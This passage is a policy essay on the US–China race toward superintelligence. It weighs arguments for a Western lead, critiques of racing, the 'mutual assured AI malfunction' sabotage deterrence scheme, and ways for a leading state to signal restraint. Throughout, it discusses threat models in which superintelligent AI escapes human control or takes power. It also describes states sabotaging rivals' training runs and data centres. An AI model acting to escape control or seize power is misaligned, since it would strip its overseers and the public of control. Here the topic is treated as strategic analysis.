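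China's commerce ministry took the September essay as proof that America wants "technological hegemony". Stan quotes the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang, who said Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet is trying to slow China down and widen America's lead. A supporter could answer that the controls make China more likely to cooperate, because a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a freeze. But a freeze would also preserve the leader's advantage, so China has some reason to see the offer as a trap.

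### What a lead does to the risk of war

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger of war. Situational Awareness predicts one of the most unstable international situations ever, with "tremendous" incentives to strike first and a real chance that the last stage of the AI race takes place during a world war. He compares the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

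He attributes much of the danger to how close the race is. If two countries approach superintelligence together, each knows that the other may soon gain a permanent lead, so each has a motive to disable the other's data centres while it still can. New weapons would also keep arriving, and each might upset the military balance again. Amodei made a related point in an interview with ChinaTalk. If America and China are level at every stage, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing, and nothing restrains either. If one side is well ahead, it has room to slow down, and the other can see that it won't win.

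However, a state that can't catch up in AI may still be able to stop the leader. Deterrence works when a state expects to lose by fighting and can live with the peace. A lead meets the first condition but may make the second harder to meet. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he says that America should offer a deal to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage its projects. A wide lead might be fairly safe once everybody has accepted it, but the motive for preventive war would be strongest while the lead was still growing.

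Probably the strongest argument about war for this position is that a Chinese lead would be dangerous too. If China were about to reach superintelligence first, America would be just as tempted to attack, with the same risk of nuclear war. A confident China might also move against Taiwan. Amodei adds that the two sides could disagree about whether nuclear weapons still deter. An attacker with a huge swarm of drones might assume, perhaps wrongly, that its victim wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. Anyone who opposes a Western lead for the sake of peace has to compare it with these dangers as well as with today's uneasy calm.

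America does not necessarily need to be far ahead. A small gap that both sides expect to last could be calmer than either a big American lead or a Chinese one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that reaching superintelligence a week early does not automatically bring supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. The argument that a near tie is dangerous therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, or something like it, that could turn a small gap into a huge one before the country behind can respond.

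### How large a lead is enough?

The current lead is much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner wants. In 2026 the best open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to six months on some assessments and by about seven months on one by the research group Epoch AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. His "healthy" lead is about two years, so America's lead would have to grow three- to eightfold. If a decade brings a century of military progress, a seven-month lead is worth a little under six years of that progress, which is a serious advantage but much smaller than the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War.

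The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months militarily meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This is a good objection when applied to near-term AI systems. It has less force against superintelligence, which might break into an enemy's computer networks without the armed forces having to retrain first. The lead in capabilities might also grow. Once AI does most AI research, the front-runner speeds up first, and a gap of a few months could contain far more progress than before.

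That feedback has started. The Irish Times reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. But Amodei distinguishes between writing all the code and doing all of an engineer's job, and Chinese laboratories can also use AI to speed up their research. The figure makes a rapid acceleration more plausible, but it doesn't show that the leader's rivals would be unable to catch up.

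Supporters also disagree about how to widen the gap. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck, and a 2026 Anthropic policy paper credits export controls with remarkable success. Aschenbrenner was much less hopeful about the controls in Situational Awareness (2024). He thought the chips China could already make were good enough for AI, and that Huawei's best was only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to be the real constraint on the largest projects, and China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as America has in total. His main remedy was to secure American laboratories, perhaps under a government project, so that spies could not copy their methods or steal a finished model.

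This disagreement also matters for the risk of war. Better security at American laboratories takes nothing from China that it has a right to, whereas chip controls visibly harm its economy. If Aschenbrenner was right about how the lead is lost, America could protect much of it by securing its laboratories, which would be less provocative than restricting chips.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

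Each month that the democracies delay AI development for safety shortens their lead over China by a month. A country that is 24 months ahead can pause for six and still be 18 months ahead, but one that is seven months ahead would be left with a single month, the near tie that supporters consider most dangerous. Amodei accounts for this limit by calling for the democracies to take more care while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably, though today's lead doesn't leave much room for that care.

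The companies in the democracies are also racing each other. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies near the frontier and one Chinese company. A laboratory that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a domestic competitor, and it loses customers if it stops. Amodei answers that laws applying to all the companies can govern this competition, which even Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls an important argument. The testing regime Amodei proposed in June is an attempt at such a law. But he also wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected much simpler measures because AI could generate trillions of dollars a year. Until a law makes companies use their lead over China for safety, they have the chance to do so but very little incentive.

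A government would also have to know how far ahead it was. Secrecy makes this hard, and officials who fear being wrong will tend to assume that their rival is close. Even a government that knew it was well ahead might not slow down. Fear of a German atomic bomb was the Allies' original reason to hurry, and by the end of 1944 they had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project, but nearly everyone else kept working. Aschenbrenner would say that wartime scientists did not see their own bomb as a threat to themselves, whereas the builders of superintelligence have a selfish reason to stop and check that it is safe. That is a fair reply, provided the builders believe in the danger when they have to decide whether to stop.

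How much extra time would help depends on how hard AI is to control. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and calls the entente a "suicide race" that both sides lose as soon as either builds it. He would rather build AI for specific tasks and wait a couple of decades for AGI if necessary. If control does take decades, a two-year lead would be too short. If control turns out to be easy, nobody needs the lead for safety. The lead matters most if the difficulty is somewhere in between, where another six months or two years of work would be enough.

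Supporters can argue that this middle range is wider because AI would do much of the research. In six months, millions of AI researchers might do work that would take people decades. But people would then be relying on the same systems whose trustworthiness was in question. Still, a lead clearly has some value for safety here, more than a tie does.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. These figures are a stranger's guesses, but someone who believed them could take the risk of losing control very seriously and still want to be first.

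### What happens to China after the West wins?

The plan ends with a bargain, but its supporters disagree on the terms. Situational Awareness offers China non-interference in its affairs, while Amodei's January essay proposes that the democracies contain the autocracies, limit how they use AI to repress their people, and help intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. He also raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Chinese citizens might welcome an end to autocracy, but the Communist Party would have to decide whether to fight or accept a bargain that ends its rule.

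Amodei has a reason for going further. He argues that even if no country can conquer the others, an autocracy with its own powerful AI could repress its people more or less forever. A temporary lead therefore does not remove the danger of lock-in, because China would reach the same technology a few years later and could use it at home. To prevent that, the coalition would have to turn its lead into lasting control over what China does with AI. The promise of non-interference gives China much less to fear, but it leaves more than a billion people exposed to the permanent dictatorship that the lead was supposed to prevent.

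Aschenbrenner's softer offer has a different problem, the commitment problem described earlier. He says America would be able to destroy China's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. A promise from a country that strong would depend entirely on the good will of its future leaders. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He hopes that America's constitutional tradition will hold, but Beijing has less reason to share that hope. IAPS says that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Party falls or the country stops being a great power.

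Some history counts in America's favor. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that position to disarm the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs in those years and could not have been confident of winning without heavy losses, so it gave up less by holding back than a country with a decisive strategic advantage would.

The United States would do better to make the offer sooner, while China still has working nuclear weapons and can punish a broken promise. Aschenbrenner rejects early agreements because China might cheat and pull ahead. He has a point, but waiting would give China the same problem, since it would then have to trust an America that could cheat without fear of the consequences.

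## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some critics of Aschenbrenner and Amodei reply that seeking a lead makes war and loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman developed this reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a month after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. They granted the main assumptions of those who favor racing and argued that anyone who accepts those assumptions should not want to race.

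### Two assumptions and three barriers

The first assumption is that superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage to the first state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress by building their own systems. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, since a state can't dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

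The second assumption is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if both assumptions are true, without arguing that they are. They find three barriers that a state would have to overcome in turn to win.

The first barrier is war. If China's leaders share the beliefs of Americans who favour racing, they will think an American AI project could leave them defenceless. They could submit or try to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that America would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. They could also try to keep up by stealing the research or the finished model, which would be easier if American laboratories were poorly secured. Very good security would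 remove China's most peaceful way of keeping up, so it may not be a harmless way to protect America's lead.

The second barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it must be both worse and more likely if the racers are right that AI would give a decisive military advantage. A system that could overpower the armed forces of a great power could also overpower the country that built it. Control is also hardest during the sudden leap in capability that would make the advantage decisive, because a method that works on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one soon afterwards. A race then gives both governments a reason to move people and computing power from controlling AI to developing it faster.

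The third barrier is the concentration of power at home. Whoever controls a system that can defeat every foreign army can probably also defeat their own country's army, police and courts. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, Katzke and Futerman warn that the usual limits on a president's power would become "merely advisory". Racing adds to this danger because the project would have to be quick and secret, leaving the public no time to decide who should control the result.

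A supporter of racing can accept much of this and still want to win. If the alternative is a Chinese victory, the third barrier makes an American victory less attractive but not worse than defeat, because a Chinese project would be under a dictatorship from the start, whereas an American one only might lead to dictatorship. The argument about power at home therefore counts against racing only if there is a real chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that countries build it together and more slowly.

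### Three ways past the risk of war

Katzke and Futerman say that America could race without a significant risk of war only if at least one of three conditions held, and they expect none of them to help.

China might not have realised what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman answer that America would then have no reason to race, because the case for racing assumes that its adversaries are racing. But this overlooks the possibility that America might expect China to realise in, say, three years, and think it best to race before then. For that plan to work, China would have to remain unaware until the race was over. If it realised shortly before the end, it would find America close to a decisive lead and have very little time to do anything except attack.

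Katzke and Futerman doubt that America could keep its project secret, because China could watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A supporter of racing could reply that China might count the data centres without knowing what the AI inside them can do. That is true, but a government that fears for its survival might respond to that uncertainty by assuming the worst.

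China might also hold off from attacking because it thinks it can win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman reply that this would require a very close race, with both countries putting nearly everything into speed and keeping no margin for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the two-year lead he wants would remove China's hope of winning and therefore a reason not to attack. A narrow lead would preserve that hope but leave America almost no time to spend on safety.

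A fourth possibility is that China understands the danger, sees the project and expects to lose, but does not attack because America has nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that Chinese leaders might expect that a limited strike would not escalate. They might, but this shows only that an attack is possible, and how serious the first barrier is depends on how likely an attack is.

The first two barriers also trade off against each other to some extent. If AI leaps ahead in a few weeks, it will be very hard to control, but China will have little warning or time to strike. If AI advances over several years, China will have plenty of time to strike, but researchers will have time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman would say that a well-informed state would see the leap coming and act before it began. Even so, a state that races need not expect both dangers at their worst.

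### Is the prize worth the cost?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a more ordinary comparison of costs and benefits to ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. They take the racer to believe that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or probably will race.

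At first they grant all four and look at the costs. They list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong aims takes power.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes pile up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand control to AI because everyone who doesn't falls behind.

Alignment by itself deals only with the first danger on the list, although racers often hope that technical work on it will make AI safe. The other dangers need laws, treaties and institutions, which usually take years to build and which AI research can't speed up much.

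Racers have a good argument that speed helps alignment. Researchers learn most from studying the most capable systems, and those systems may soon do much of the research themselves, so slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the outcome depends on how much safety work researchers do before AI reaches each new level of capability. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these are of little use if competition keeps a laboratory from stopping when a model fails one.

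Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. They think the size of its lead may matter more than crossing some threshold first, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine that the first country across could dominate everyone below. If AI advanced through numbered levels, for example, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a rival 15 levels behind would be hard, because the rival could steal the leading model, train its own on that model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might still open a huge gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

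These doubts about the benefits of winning also weaken part of the argument about the dangers of racing. If China could survive coming second, it has less reason to start a war to avoid it. The two halves of the argument fit together best if leaders overestimate what AI can do. The danger of an attack depends on what governments *believe* AI can do, so a race for an advantage that never materializes would still bring most of that danger, without the benefits.

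Mateusz, a researcher at Katzke's organisation, Convergence Analysis, considered this outcome in a 2025 post. America might end up strong enough to win a war against China but only with heavy losses, or the two might end up evenly armed. Either could lead to a stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars that might escalate and AI involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. America would have taken the risks of racing and would still have to bargain with China.

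A year after *Against racing to AGI*, the same two philosophers and the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall wrote about three risks of an AI race: war, loss of control, and losing the race. Advocates of racing can easily neglect the obvious danger of losing, since they compare an American victory with a Chinese one as though America could choose between them. If America's efforts persuade China to race in earnest, they might produce the Chinese victory they were supposed to prevent.

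Tegmark makes a bolder "suicide race" argument in *The Hopium Wars*, claiming that the winner gains nothing. He thinks that even a person who fears dictatorship much more than extinction should not build the AI, since AI that escapes control protects nobody from dictatorship. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the milder claim that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish person.

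Tegmark's argument is simple, but it depends on AGI being almost impossible to control. One reader of his essay replied that decent plans for controlling it exist and that, although they don't justify rushing, leaders who hope they will work won't see the race as suicide. The other critics of racing don't need so strong a claim, because they can accept that the winner might come out ahead and still argue that racing is a bad gamble.

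### Leaders who are only half convinced

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments believe in superintelligence strongly enough to race for it. But leaders may give superintelligence a 10% chance, or change their minds as the news changes. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

Doubt lowers the risk of war more than it lowers the appeal of racing. A president who sees a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence will decide everything might spend tens of billions of dollars on it as insurance. The same odds would probably not persuade anyone to bomb a nuclear-armed country. So America could well be convinced enough to race while China is not convinced enough to attack. Katzke and Futerman leave little room for this because they treat belief as something a state either has or lacks.

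The danger of losing control doesn't shrink in the same way, because people's ability to control an AI system doesn't depend on whether their leaders believe in it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, the complacency that keeps governments from attacking may also keep them from taking rogue AI seriously. When leaders are only half convinced, the case against racing rests more on loss of control and less on war.

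War could still come in two other ways, neither of which requires a belief in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but the power of an AI system is hard to measure. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing that it would win. A race would also tend to bring AI into military decisions sooner, leaving people less time to think.

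Leaders may not stay half convinced. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government might be unconcerned about its rival's project for years, then become frightened in the project's last few months. Calm early in a race is therefore weak evidence that the race would end peacefully.

### Does the argument apply to a general lead?

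Many people in Washington want America to stay ahead of China in technology but have no plan to be the first to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say this was the dominant view in American politics when they wrote, and that pursuing a general advantage need not include a race. The three barriers come from the prospect that a project will leave other countries at its owner's mercy, and better chips, richer companies and more useful software don't create that prospect.

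Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar distinction. They think a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody talks about a race to the highest GDP. If winning doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, a country that falls behind can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

The critique doesn't show that the United States should let China overtake it, or that export controls are a mistake. It also doesn't fully apply to Amodei's original plan. Katzke and Futerman treat his "robust military superiority" as a decisive advantage, but he may want less than that. If so, he doesn't share the first assumption, and China has less reason to fear for its survival.

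The distinction is harder to keep in practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing if its main motive is to reach AGI before others, and they expect such a country to avoid slowing itself down and to try to slow its rivals. But China can't see America's motives, and new data centres and restrictions on chips look much the same whether America wants a stronger economy or superintelligence. The companies responsible for America's general lead also say openly that they are trying to build AGI.

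Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to need unusually large data centres that outsiders could tell apart from ordinary commercial ones. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites. Someone who wants America to have only a general lead would therefore have to say where it would stop, and let others check that it had. Otherwise the policy could alarm China almost as much as racing does.

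### What if the rival races anyway?

The best reply from supporters of racing is that China will build superintelligence whatever America does. If so, most of the danger would exist even if America held back, and holding back would only ensure that America lost the race.

Katzke and Futerman imagine that America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, there is a 20% chance that China builds it instead, which America would consider as disastrous as losing control, whatever followed. On these numbers, a state that cares only about its own survival will race. Katzke and Futerman think that the added dangers of war and of upheaval at home make stopping the better choice. For the danger of war alone to justify stopping, going ahead would need about an 11% chance of leading to an equally disastrous war, assuming that stopping carried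 no such risk. But if China's chance of building superintelligence were 80% rather than 20%, a modest risk of war would not be enough to make America stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is *certain* that its rival will race. In the simple payoff table they use to illustrate their argument, a country whose rival races scores 0 if it holds back and 1 if it joins in, so joining is better. But they note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, a difference the table doesn't capture. They mainly answer that such certainty is unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and America's choices affect what China does. Like Katzke and Futerman, they describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is less useful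 to a country already in one.

Two recent mathematical models reach opposite conclusions about whether racing defeats its own purpose. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. A country that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes it. Because the harm is the same whether the country races or waits, it doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. Tan concludes that greater danger won't slow the race, and that even a smaller disaster serving as a warning wouldn't stop it. One remedy would be to share the winnings so that coming second is bearable.

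Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can each pause or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that if a country thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is its best choice even when the other races. If neither fears catastrophe enough, the only stable outcome is that both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. The team is not neutral, since Dung is a member and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the team concedes that the room for a pause currently seems limited.

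The models differ on whether a country that stays out of the race makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose that China will race regardless, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and will dominate America if it succeeds. If the risk stays at 15% when America joins, America should join, as Tan says. Now suppose that joining raises the risk to 25%, because both countries cut corners, and gives America an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing would then cut the chance of Chinese domination from 85% to 37.5% but add ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. In that case, America should hold back only if catastrophe is more than 4.75 times as bad as domination.

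Given those numbers, a government that sees conquest and extinction as equally final would race. A longtermist who thinks extinction is far worse than Chinese rule might not, but one who expects Chinese rule to be permanent and nearly worthless would agree with the government. This disagreement over values divided forum users in 2024, and modeling the race cannot settle it.

One reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark what America should do if China were plainly rushing towards AGI. Tegmark replied that neither country needs an agreement to hold back, because neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting its own companies build a machine that would overthrow it. Another reader objected that leaders might accept *some* chance of losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over. A third thought warnings could backfire, since officials who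 believed AGI was extremely dangerous might want to study one in a laboratory before their enemies had it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that America could also develop better ways to control AI and give them away, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. America could do this without joining the race or trusting China to stop. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar help would make a Chinese project less dangerous to everyone. But AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an army, so some of the research that made China's AI safer could make China stronger too.

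## The case for leading while deterring or reassuring rivals

Sharing safety research would make a Chinese AI project less dangerous, but it would not stop Beijing from fearing an American one. Several writers accept that the two countries will go on competing, and look for ways to keep that fear from leading to war. Some want each country to threaten the other's most dangerous projects. Others want America to reassure its rivals, or to become so hard to cripple that nobody gains by attacking it.

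### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They want America to stay competitive in AI and to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. To deter other great powers, they rely on "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI before it succeeds. A state that expects to be sabotaged has much less reason to try.

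MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But a state practising MAIM strikes a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to America's efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and its early steps give the other side a chance to back down.

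MAIM is partly a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states already have the motive and the means, because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They also want governments to make the arrangement more orderly, which would require several things:

- Each state tells the others what kind of project it would attack. The main example is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people, the likely start of an intelligence explosion.
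- Each can see enough of the others' work to know whether such a project is under way, at first through spying and later through inspections.
- Nobody protects its AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.
- Rivals talk often enough that none of them mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war.

This approach appeals to people worried about war because a state has less reason to attack now if it knows it can still stop its rival later.

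### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems worth going to war over. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code, and there may be no obvious point at which this help becomes research done without people. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government might miss the breakthrough that lets its rival dominate, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

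David Abecassis pressed the point further in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control. Abecassis thinks waiting until AI can do all AI research means waiting until the last possible moment. The plan is also circular, because states are meant to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

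Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

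That example is a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the American power grid, it may well protect American data centres too, and China could then no longer use the threat of sabotage to restrain America.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Abecassis notes that developers watch a training run closely and can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, America and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of work on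 nuclear strategy, doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr recalls this doubt in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Abecassis uses a standard distinction between denial, which makes the unwanted act fail, and punishment, which makes the other side regret the act even if it succeeds. If sabotage only causes delay, a government that expects to rule the world or be ruled will probably accept the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten punishment, which carries a greater risk of a wider war than denial does.

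The RAND authors raised a simpler problem. A state would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well defy the threat and keep building. The threat could even give it a reason to hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the most severe sabotage. If it refused inspections and fortified its data centres, its rivals would learn that it was belligerent and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". This is a weaker claim than that MAIM would create a stable stand-off, because it says only that MAIM could slow the contest and give rivals more information. A rival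 that learned of the state's belligerence after trying the milder forms of sabotage would have few peaceful options left.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without the doctrine, so it seems sensible to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. The RAND researchers fear that a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence would make both states more paranoid. There is little evidence for either view, because no two states have yet run such a regime.

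Abecassis would keep the threat but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge amounts of computing power in one place. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily than a program's abilities. But America would then be deterring all advanced AI development, including its own, and would no longer be trying to lead it.

### Showing restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence to leave them alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what America could do to earn some of that trust. They worry about *trampling*, in which America uses an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means showing rivals that a leading state would not do this, even if its AI made it easy.

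America could keep its lead under this strategy. It would give up only the option of dominating its rivals, in return for a lower risk that they attack first. Patell and Guest point out that America sometimes made a similar choice in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The difficulty is the commitment problem described earlier. A state can make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so political scientists look for *costly signals*, actions that give other states a reason to believe a promise because an insincere state would be unlikely to take them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

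| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose face by breaking the vow |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A government mobilises its troops |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A government keeps paying for a nuclear base in an ally's country |
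| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the money if it keeps its word | A government that has threatened war builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it does fight |

In three of these examples, states are trying to show that they will fight. It is harder for a state to show that it won't, especially if it may soon be overwhelmingly strong.

An American government that secretly meant to dominate China once its own AI was ready would gladly spend a great deal to look peaceful until then. It might even spend more than an honest government would, because it has more to gain from avoiding war in the meantime. Beijing can therefore learn almost nothing from sunk costs and instalment costs, since both kinds of government would pay them and paying would not change how either behaved afterwards.

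In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as everything an aggressive government would gain by domination. Beijing then doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, because even an aggressive one would keep its word. Ordinary penalties are far smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and a country that could dominate the world would have little need for a good reputation. A penalty that matters to today's America may be trivial to a vastly stronger one, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*.

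They call the other main difficulty the *type shift problem*. Chinese leaders might believe the current president completely and still fear the next one, or fear that power will change the current one. In the model, China attacks despite an otherwise convincing signal if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm of war divided by the harm of trampling. If Chinese leaders thought trampling ten times as bad as war, any chance above 10% would lead them to attack.

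Reducible costs look more promising because they don't depend on anyone's reputation. America could put many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If America attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have kept their bargain. But the chips would have to be worth more to America than domination, and Congress might refuse to send that many abroad. A very powerful America might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

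Some of the other measures could start sooner. American companies could write respect for national sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could insist on hearing about secret AI weapons programmes that the Pentagon may currently disclose to only a few legislators, and could demand a say before any first strike.

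Such laws need careful drafting. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike that involved no soldiers and lasted only hours. New rules for AI superweapons could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that America expects to have some, though Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

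### Giving up the ability to attack

More ambitiously, America could act now to make trampling very difficult or impossible for itself later, whoever was president. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. If it worked and Beijing could confirm that, changes of leader would no longer be a problem.

America might reassure China by building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably. China would also have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others, which might mean tracking computing power across the United States. An AI that only did peaceful science could still invent something with a military use, and even a peaceful system might help build a successor without these limits.

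America could instead build the limits into its weapons. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, since otherwise America could attack with the rest. America might also feed them false evidence of a Chinese attack to unlock them, and China might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace, because a missile's location is easier to detect than who started a war.

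Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if America strikes first. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Beijing may find that precedent less reassuring, because America joined the deal under one president and left it under the next, in 2018.

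### Reassuring a rival who is unsure

Patell and Guest accept that none of this would fully reassure a government that was certain America was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it to trample its rivals. But Chinese leaders will probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get it, and what it would do with it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary. America then only has to keep their fear below the level at which war seems worthwhile.

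Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America gets it if so, and a 40% chance that America would then trample China. Together, these imply a 10% chance that America tramples China. If restraint measures cut the 40% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough for Chinese leaders to watch rather than attack.

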